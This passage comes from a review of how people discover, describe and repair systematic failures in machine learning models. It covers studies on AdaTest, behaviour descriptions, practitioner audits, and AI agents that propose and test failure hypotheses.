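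The topic images had no such advantage on more ordinary photos. On ImageNet V2, a newer set of photos collected to resemble ImageNet's, accuracy for the six categories rose from 65.0% to 71.7% with generic images and to 69.4% with topic images. A company whose customers mostly send ordinary photos might do just as well by collecting more ordinary photos.

Gao and colleagues conclude that users can fix the bugs they discover, but the users only found the bugs, while the researchers chose the training settings and did the fine-tuning. The researchers also didn't fine-tune on images from Domino's slices or from the reduced version of AdaVision, so the experiment can't show whether a better discovery tool leads to a better repair. If the stated settings of five training steps with 16 images each are literally correct, each run used at most 80 of the 600 images, and far fewer than 600 would have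 been enough.

A repair doesn't always need new images. Zhang and colleagues started from the hypothesis that a detector misses bicycles partly hidden by a person. They scored the objects in the existing training set by how closely they matched this description, then trained the detector with more emphasis on the failure-prone ones. The detector's performance on bicycles improved significantly, but here too the researchers made the repair themselves.

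### When a repair creates a new failure

Ribeiro and Lundberg found that a single round of repair often replaces one failure with another. They used two versions of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, one that detected duplicate questions and one that classified sentiment. They measured side effects with existing CheckList tests and counted a topic as failing if the model got more than 20% of it wrong. Before any repair, the duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

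For each task, the researchers picked six topics with high failure rates and made two sets of repair data. For the first set, they took 50 examples per topic from CheckList's templates. For the second, they started with five examples, used AdaTest to find failures, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process until new failures became hard to find. The process took about three rounds per topic for questions and four for sentiment, and produced around 40 to 55 tests per topic.

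The sentiment model had wrongly rated neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After one round of fine-tuning it got these right, but it often rated *any* statement about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". The fine-tuning examples had all been neutral, so the model could predict the answer from the topic alone. A second round of testing found this shortcut, and adding negative statements to the training data removed it.

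A similar problem arose in detecting duplicate questions. The researchers taught the model that asking how to become more patient is the same as asking how to become less irritable. The model then also treated questions about becoming "more" of one quality and "more" of its opposite as duplicates, and matched unrelated pairs such as "more British" and "less American". None of the CheckList topics tested for exactly these mistakes, so a team relying on a fixed set of tests could have missed them.

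In most cases, the AdaTest data fixed the topics used for training and some others without breaking any. The CheckList data often broke other topics. The table gives accuracy after repairs on all six topics, on each task's usual test set and on a harder one from a different source:

| | Before | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, usual test set | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
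| Questions, harder set | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, usual test set | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder set | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Repetition seems to be an important part of the difference. When Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned only on AdaTest's first round, the repairs tended to break other topics too. But they didn't run several rounds with CheckList, and a team that did might get some of the same benefit.

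They describe the drop in accuracy on the usual test sets as negligible or not significant. For questions, the drop of 0.8 points was statistically significant. The model made about a tenth more mistakes (8.9% instead of 8.1%) on the kind of question it was built for. The count of broken topics is also lenient, since a topic whose error rate rises from 5% to 19% doesn't count as broken.

### A product team repairs its own model

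The only case with practitioners is also in Ribeiro and Lundberg. A team at a large software company was building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". The team had already labelled data, found bugs with CheckList, and used GPT-3 to write extra training examples for those bugs. AdaTest used the same version of GPT-3.

After a five-minute demonstration, two members of the team tested the model for an hour. They found kinds of failure they hadn't thought to test for, such as failures on tasks that follow a clause beginning with "while". They also found failures they believed they had fixed, including false alarms on sentences like "John will wait for the decision".

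One of them then spent about three hours on repairs. As in the researchers' own experiments, the early fixes caused new problems. After training on passive sentences that do describe tasks ("the experiment will be run next week"), the model also flagged passive sentences that don't ("the event will be attended by the dean"). The next round of testing caught this.

Ribeiro and Lundberg collected and labelled two new datasets from sources that the team hadn't used for training. These are the F1 scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

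| | Original model | With the team's GPT-3 examples | With AdaTest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 77.3 |
| Dataset 2 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 76.5 |

This is better evidence of practical value than any count of failures. The people who found the failures also repaired them, in a model they needed for their work, and the repaired model did better on new data from two sources. The comparison is also demanding, because the team had worked hard on the same problem with the same language model.

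The evidence still comes from one team and one model, without a control group. The team used AdaTest after its earlier efforts, so it already knew a lot about how the model fails. Nobody knows what another four hours with the old methods would have achieved. The researchers who built AdaTest also labelled the test data, and they don't report whether the labellers could see the models' answers. They might also have left out a case that went badly.

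A second product team, which maintained a model for matching text to videos, found gender bias in a single AdaTest session and passed the finding on to its own repair process. The team said the tool was extremely valuable, but the paper gives no measurements of the repaired model.

### Telling users about failures that remain

When developers can't fix a failure, they can warn the people who use the model. Cabrera and colleagues tested such warnings, which they call *behaviour descriptions*, on 225 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers along with descriptions of where the AI was weak. The researchers excluded 16 people from the analysis, most for failing an attention check.

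The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix its accuracy. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, two of the five from one weak group and one of the five from another. For reviews, the weak groups were those under 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. When an item belonged to a weak group, people in the third condition saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

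In the review task, people who had the AI and the descriptions were about 14 points more accurate than people working alone. For birds, the difference was about 8 points and only just significant (p = 0.048). For satellite images, the difference was not significant, probably because people were already about 90% accurate on their own.

These comparisons combine the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having an AI. Comparing the two groups that had the AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, and their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

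Descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, presumably because they accepted its mistakes. The descriptions brought accuracy back up. A user who has been warned that the AI confuses two species also knows to consider the one the AI didn't choose.

In the review task, descriptions made no significant difference in either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions weren't actionable enough, since people didn't know whether to override the AI. But a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, a user who reverses its answers will be right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them in both weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The AI alone got 73%, and the average participant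 did worse, even with descriptions. A description such as "This is probably genuine, because the AI is usually wrong about short reviews" might have worked better than a percentage.

The researchers wrote the descriptions and made sure they were true, so this study tests whether people can use a true finding. A discovery tool would sometimes produce wrong descriptions, just as many hypotheses were wrong in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues. A false warning could lead people to reject correct answers.

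Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, went a step further and had algorithms find the groups. Their method looks for regions of the data where people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each one. Participants learned about these regions from examples with feedback, then looked for traffic lights in blurred photos with an AI's help. There were about 50 people in each condition:

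| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's help, no training | 77.2% |
| Training on the new method's regions | 82.6% |
| Training on Domino's regions | 80.4% |

Only the new method was significantly better than no training (p = 0.042, corrected for multiple tests). But the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training is hardly larger than its standard error of 1.9 points, so the study doesn't show that one set of regions was better. The Domino group's training was also shorter and had no written descriptions. In a second task, answering exam-style questions with help from GPT-3.5, training made no difference (74.4% against 75.0%).

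An earlier study by some of the same researchers more directly addresses whether correct beliefs improve decisions. Participants had to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so accurately. Those who did made significantly better decisions with the AI afterwards. This fits the idea that a correct hypothesis helps, though careful people may simply be better at both tasks.

### The missing trial

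Nobody appears to have randomly assigned practitioners to discovered slices or to a baseline, such as random errors, and then measured the quality of their repairs or deployment decisions. Several studies come close but stop before the repair or decision, or test a different kind of tool.

In *DeepSeer* (2023), 28 graduate students each used one of two tools to debug a small text classifier. Those with the new tool correctly explained 4.3 of five errors on average, compared with 1.9 for those with LIME, an older explanation method. They also suggested improvements, such as adding a component that helps the model remember earlier words, but nobody retrained the model to test them. Barlow's participants also proposed collecting data, but nobody did so.

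Joshi had two experts rate, from 1 to 5, the fixes that participants proposed for failed coding agents. Developers' fixes scored 2.6 with the raw log, 3.4 with a chatbot's explanation and 4.3 with Joshi's report. Fixes from people in non-technical jobs scored 1.4, 2.8 and 3.8. Nobody applied the fixes. In *HiBug2*, four practitioners predicted whether a repair, adding images from a slice, could improve a model. The deployment ratings collected by Adebayo and colleagues come closest to measuring a decision, but they concern explanations of individual predictions.

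In a trial of repairs, researchers could give every practitioner the same model, the same few hours and the same limit of 600 new training images. One group would see slices and another would see random errors. A third condition, which needs no participants, would use 600 generic images. Generic images did surprisingly well in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would use the same training procedure for everyone's images, so that programming skill didn't affect the result. They would then measure accuracy on failing groups chosen in advance, on control topics and on ordinary photos. They should also record each person's hypotheses and test them, to see whether a poor repair came from a false belief or from a poor choice of images.

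The number of practitioners would matter more than the number of photos. In an invented example, repair gains vary between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the true difference between two groups is 5 points. A study would need about 40 people in each group to detect that difference four times out of five. Fine-tuning 80 copies of a classifier takes little compute, so the main expense would be the practitioners' time.

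To study deployment decisions, researchers could give each person a product description and several models, and ask whether to launch each model, restrict its use or hold it back. Some of the models would have a serious failure that the product's users would often encounter, and others would have failures that hardly matter to those users. The researchers could score each decision by the harm it would cause or prevent, including the benefit lost by holding back a model that would have worked.

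## Choosing participants and settings, and how far the results carry

Practitioners would be the natural participants for such trials, but they are busy and expensive, so many studies have used students or crowd workers. How much that weakens a result depends on what the researchers want to claim.

### What different participants know

Students who have taken a machine learning course are suitable participants for comparing slicing algorithms on everyday photos, as Johnson and colleagues did. They can recognise what the photos show, such as a giraffe behind a fence, they know roughly how classifiers go wrong, and the same readers judge every algorithm. A study with students can't estimate how often radiologists would be right about a chest X-ray model, because a student may not recognise a chest drain. Students also have no product to launch, so their answers are weak evidence of whether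 a company would act on a finding.

The people who build a model know where its data came from, which labels are unreliable and what they could change, so a study of them can support the claim that a tool adds something to normal practice. But their beliefs about the model can be wrong. For example, the product team that tried AdaTest found failures it thought it had already fixed.

Domain experts know which situations the model will meet. The six experts who tried *VISLIX* had worked on driver assistance and automated driving for nearly seven years on average. One of them noticed that some of a car detector's "false alarms" were real cars the labeller had missed, and later spotted a cluster of photos of people with horses that the algorithm hadn't returned as a slice. But three of the six spent their session on detectors for dogs and chairs, where knowing about driving helps little.

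Expertise also didn't prevent a biased search. One expert suspected that snow was a problem for the car detector and searched for cars in snowy weather. The resulting group had five false alarms and eight missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. These figures imply that the detector found only three of the group's 11 cars, compared with 78% of cars overall. But the tool searches only explanations of the detector's errors, so snowy photos without an error couldn't appear in the results. Snow may well be a problem, but a search limited to errors would make the detector look unreliable in almost any weather.

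People affected by a model know what they would write or ask, and which mistakes would hurt them. In the AdaTest study, for example, raters accepted political statements twice as often when the writer shared their politics. A sample of affected people can support the claim that a failure is realistic and matters to them, but not claims about how common it is or what causes it, and a handful of people can't represent everyone in their group. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) points out that affected people can also be hard to recruit, motivate and support as auditors.

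### Twelve people auditing language models

The AdaTest++ study by Rastogi and colleagues used two kinds of participants for two purposes. The first six were researchers who had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They each thought aloud for about an hour while looking for failures in a sentiment classifier, first from scratch and then starting from known failures.

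Some of their ideas came from what they already knew. One recalled research showing that models struggle with negation, and another asked the tool for a list of controversial topics from Reddit. Other ideas came from failures they had just seen, such as the guess about sentences with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. One researcher noticed the classifier tended to rate sentences containing "too" as negative.

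Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five fill-in prompts and added them to the tool. They then gave the tool to six practitioners at a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers, who worked alone for 30 minutes after a short training session. Three looked for bias against social groups in Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier. The other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3.

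Some of the practitioners tested their hypotheses well. One suspected that the bot made up proofs, so they asked it to prove some statements known to be true and others known to be false. The same person kept adding "+ 5" to a sum to see when the bot would get it wrong. Another practitioner believed that the classifier wrongly labelled any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative. They had noticed the pattern in one topic and tested it in another by asking for sentences that explained someone's criminal history, which produced eight failures.

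Other practitioners looked only for evidence that supported their hypothesis. One asked for sentences showing bias against Mormons and never tried unbiased sentences about them. But a classifier may be right to rate a hostile sentence as negative. A better test would keep the sentence neutral and change only the religion.

The researchers' sessions are good evidence of how experienced auditors work, which is what Rastogi and colleagues wanted from them. The practitioners' sessions show that people with less experience can use the same strategies. Rastogi and colleagues did not check whether either group's final beliefs about the model were true. The practitioners created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped, so a company that relies on one tester will probably miss most of what others would find.

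### Why the failure rate is not a score for the tool

The practitioners found about 0.83 failures per minute, though the averages in the paper are closer to 0.79 (0.92 for the classifier and 0.65 for the bot). Rastogi and colleagues call the rate comparable to those in earlier studies, citing 0.2 to 0.5 with CheckList and 0.6 to 2 with AdaTest.

That comparison isn't controlled. Participants in the earlier studies got a specific topic and some tests to start from, which Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge made the work simpler. The studies also differed in the models tested and the length of the sessions. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting, while the AdaTest++ figures count all the tests people saved. Some of those tests are doubtful as failures. The instructions defined a failure as an answer that is very likely false, but the reported failures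 include the bot's opinion that the best band is "probably Radiohead".

Failure rates from different papers are a poor basis for comparing tools. Yang and colleagues later had students test ChatGPT with what was essentially a rebuilt version of AdaTest, and the students found about 0.44 failures per minute, a lower rate than the one reported for the original AdaTest.

### When nobody knows the right answer

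AdaTest let users mark a model's output only as pass or fail. Rastogi and colleagues added a "not sure" option, which the practitioners used for about 3% of the tests they saved for the classifier and 13% of those they saved for the bot.

Many of these cases exposed gaps in how the task was defined. The classifier rated "She is a single mother who is working to support her children" as positive. The practitioners couldn't say whether that was right, because nobody had specified whether "sentiment" meant the writer's attitude or how pleasant the situation was. Another practitioner told the bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. It answered 32, which is correct but doesn't follow the false pattern. Retraining wouldn't solve either problem until someone decided what the model was supposed to do.

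Uncertain cases also affect the measurement, because the performance gap assumes that every input has a true label. Of the saved tests of the bot, 42% would be failures if all the "not sure" tests were really passes, and 55% if they were all failures. Neither number estimates how often the bot is wrong, since people had gone looking for failures, but a similar uncertainty in a fair sample could decide whether a hypothesis passes.

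### Practitioners testing their own products

Yang and colleagues came a step closer to real conditions with Weaver, a tool that helps people decide what to test. The user types a seed concept, such as "online toxicity". A language model lists related concepts, and Weaver recommends ten that are relevant but differ from one another. The user picks some and writes tests for them, by default with AdaTest.

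Two practitioners tried Weaver on systems they were building, one that turned transcripts into instructions and a plug-in that explained unfamiliar code. Yang and colleagues recruited both practitioners through their own contacts. A researcher joined each of them for about three hours, gave feedback and helped them think of seed concepts.

The first practitioner found that the instructions always followed the order of the transcript, even when the speaker had made a detour and the steps needed rearranging. This practitioner then tried changing the prompt. The second started with general seeds about summarising code and got generic suggestions. The suggestions became much more useful when the seed described what novice programmers find hard about data visualisation code. The practitioner said that choosing this seed had meant stating the plug-in's goal explicitly for the first time, though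 too late to redesign the product.

An experiment with giraffes could not have produced these findings, because they depended on practitioners who knew what their products were for and could judge which failures mattered. But nobody knows what they would have found without Weaver. The second practitioner's main insight came from thinking about who would use the plug-in, and a researcher could prompt that with a question, without any software. A fair comparison would keep the researcher and the three hours, and remove only the recommended concepts.

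Yang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, but with 20 graduate students. The students tested how well ChatGPT could identify a text's stance on feminism and, in a second task, on climate change. Each student used Weaver for one task and a version without recommendations for the other, with AdaTest's suggested tests available in both. With Weaver, they identified 58% more concepts, covering 48% more groups of related concepts. They found the same number of failures with either version, about 11 per session.

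Yang and colleagues expect the extra concepts to reveal more failures in longer sessions, because people without Weaver would run out of ideas. This is plausible but untested. The students spent the last five minutes of each session only choosing concepts for future testing, so they had not tested some of the extra ones. The recommendations also affected what students considered. Those using Weaver rarely looked at women in science and engineering, which others had thought of by themselves.

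The two studies complement each other, as Yang and colleagues say. The experiment shows that the recommendations cause people to explore more widely, and the case studies show that a practitioner can find something useful while exploring. But concluding that the recommendations help practitioners find more important failures requires combining the two studies, and the evidence about practitioners comes from two people who had a researcher beside them.

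### From small classifiers to language models and agents

Most of the controlled studies tested models that were weak even by the standards of their time, but the studies' main warnings also apply to stronger models. A search that favours errors will exaggerate the failure rate for any model, and readers will still describe the same examples differently. But the studies' percentages, such as the 73% of hypotheses that were correct with Domino in 2023, aren't reliable estimates for present-day models.

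Newer models still have patterns in their errors. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 for a one-word answer to whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly chose Montreal. It also wrongly said that Paris is south of Ulaanbaatar. Both errors would make sense if the model treated colder cities as more northerly. A practitioner could check this fairly easily by asking the model about many pairs of cities, some where the colder city is further north and some where it isn't.

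Checking gets much harder when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of all requests but on 3% of one kind, six times the usual rate. A sample of 40 examples of that kind, the most that Johnson and colleagues used per hypothesis, would contain no failures about 30% of the time. With 150 examples, and a rule that three or more failures confirm the hypothesis, a practitioner would detect the problem 83% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4%.

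Open-ended answers add another difficulty. They usually have no label to compare them with, so researchers often have a second model judge them. Suppose 1% of the answers are bad, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Then only about one flagged answer in six is bad. A slice discovery algorithm that groups the flagged answers would mostly group the judge's mistakes, and a careful reader could write an accurate description of where the judge fails instead of where the tested model fails.

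With agents, even a clear failure can be hard to describe. If a report is missing, the calculation may have been too difficult, the agent may never have started writing, or it may have tried to save the file and failed, and each problem needs a different fix. The classifier in the photo studies would have given the same answer if run twice on the same picture, but an agent may fail at a task and then succeed on a second attempt, so a single run is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

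### How recent slice discovery papers evaluate themselves

Three slice discovery papers from 2025 and 2026 give people an important role in their motivation or method, but none appears to include a user study.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues come closest to involving a person. Their algorithm selects examples for an annotator to label as inside or outside the slice, so that it can learn the slice's boundaries from few labels. In the experiments, though, existing labels from a collection of online comments replaced the annotator. For the slice of comments labelled "disagree", the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

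Stored labels make the annotator's job look easier than it is, because someone has already decided what the slice is and the labels never change. A real annotator may revise their idea of the slice after 50 examples. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If 80% of the comments fell outside it, an algorithm that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the hypotheses generated by GH-ESD, their method for object detectors, with 42 that experts wrote for its benchmark. On the detection half of the benchmark, GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2. In another test, a language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses and 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations meant the same as one of the experts' hypotheses. At one minute per item, a reader would need under two hours for GH-ESD's list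 and 61 hours for HiBug2's.

The judge, however, was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, and a model may rate its own wording too highly. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because the researchers replaced every detector error outside the known slices with the right answer. The algorithms therefore never had to separate a pattern from ordinary noise, which is much of a practitioner's work. The researchers have built an interactive version in which users choose the hypotheses to check, and it would suit a human study well.

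*CB-SLICE* works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use these to predict the class. It can therefore report which concept the model got wrong. One of its slices contains pairs of handwritten digits for which the model predicts a 2 on the right when the digit is a 3. A practitioner could act on that. The researchers hadn't planted this failure, so they had no known answer to score the slice against, and they judged it and other new slices only by looking at examples. A user study could have tested people's hypotheses about these slices on new digits.

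Four practitioners compared *HiBug2* with its predecessor, and all four preferred HiBug2 for coherence, coverage, usefulness and overall experience. If they had chosen at random, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four picking HiBug2 on any given question. More importantly, the study measured what they preferred rather than what they had learned.

### AI models as readers

By late 2026, language models can look at failures, propose what they have in common and test the idea, which is much of what the participants in these studies did. If models do this well enough, it may matter less whether people can describe a slice.

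*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The system starts with a failed run by an agent and uses a language model to propose what caused the failure and what condition triggered it. It then builds new tasks that keep this condition but change details such as the subject or the data, runs the agent on them, and uses another model call to judge whether the same error recurs. If there are at least three new tasks and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent rather than to the original task. Finally, it groups similar failures and describes each group.

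It collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and agent software, and wrote 536 descriptions. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions it had assigned to failures, and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar descriptions that didn't apply. People reading photo slices agreed with each other much less often, but the annotators had an easier job because they only had to judge an existing description.

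Testing on new tasks is better than what most human participants did, but the new tasks all contain the suspected trigger, so they can't show whether the error is rarer without it. For example, according to one description, when the required output is a JSON file, the agent keeps researching and never creates it. If the agent does the same with spreadsheets, the description has the wrong trigger.

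The recurrence rule is also lenient, because a task counts if the failure recurs in just one of several attempts. Suppose an agent makes some error in 30% of its runs, whatever the task. With three attempts at each of three new tasks, the error would pass the test 73% of the time, and so would any trigger the model had proposed for it. The descriptions cover an average of only 2.3 failures each, so many rest on very few cases.

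Studies of AI models doing other kinds of research suggest that they are worse at checking hypotheses than at proposing them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had agents explain how small parts of a language model work. The stronger agents usually proposed hypotheses that fitted the evidence, but often failed to validate them because their test plans were incomplete or their code didn't run properly. In *Unsatz* (2026), agents ran experiments to work out the rules of simulated worlds. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, more than any other model. In 268 of the 490 failed attempts, the agent had collected enough data to fit the right answer but settled on a wrong one. The agents also chose between revised theories by how well the theories fitted existing data instead of how well they predicted new results. A person who trusts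 a hypothesis because it fits the slice makes the same mistake.

Agents can design good controls, though. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), they searched for the internal features a language model uses to represent particular concepts. To check that a feature responded to the Portuguese language, Claude Opus 4.8 tested it on a French sentence about Brazil and a Spanish translation, and neither activated it. The practitioner who investigated bias against Mormons needed a control of this kind. The agents did worse than an expert baseline at showing that changing a feature changed the model's behaviour.

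Only one of these sources compares how people and models correct their mistakes. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded both while they worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. They corrected similar shares of the wrong conclusions they had accepted, 11 of 15 (73%) for people and 451 of 593 (76%) for models. The totals aren't comparable, since people don't say everything they think and the models' figures come only from games they won. The models won those games with 142 wrong conclusions still uncorrected.

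None of these studies compares an AI reader with a person on the same failure slices. If AI readers are better, researchers will no longer need people to estimate how well a slice can be described, but they will need to know what people do with descriptions that are sometimes false. An experiment could give practitioners a list of AI-written hypotheses, some known to be wrong, and measure how many of the wrong ones they act on. Half the participants could also see the tests that had failed or never finished, which *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* recommends keeping visible for human reviewers.

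People also have to decide what counts as a failure. An AI reader could find every sentence about single mothers that a classifier rates as positive, but whether that rating is a mistake depends on what the product is for and who will use it.
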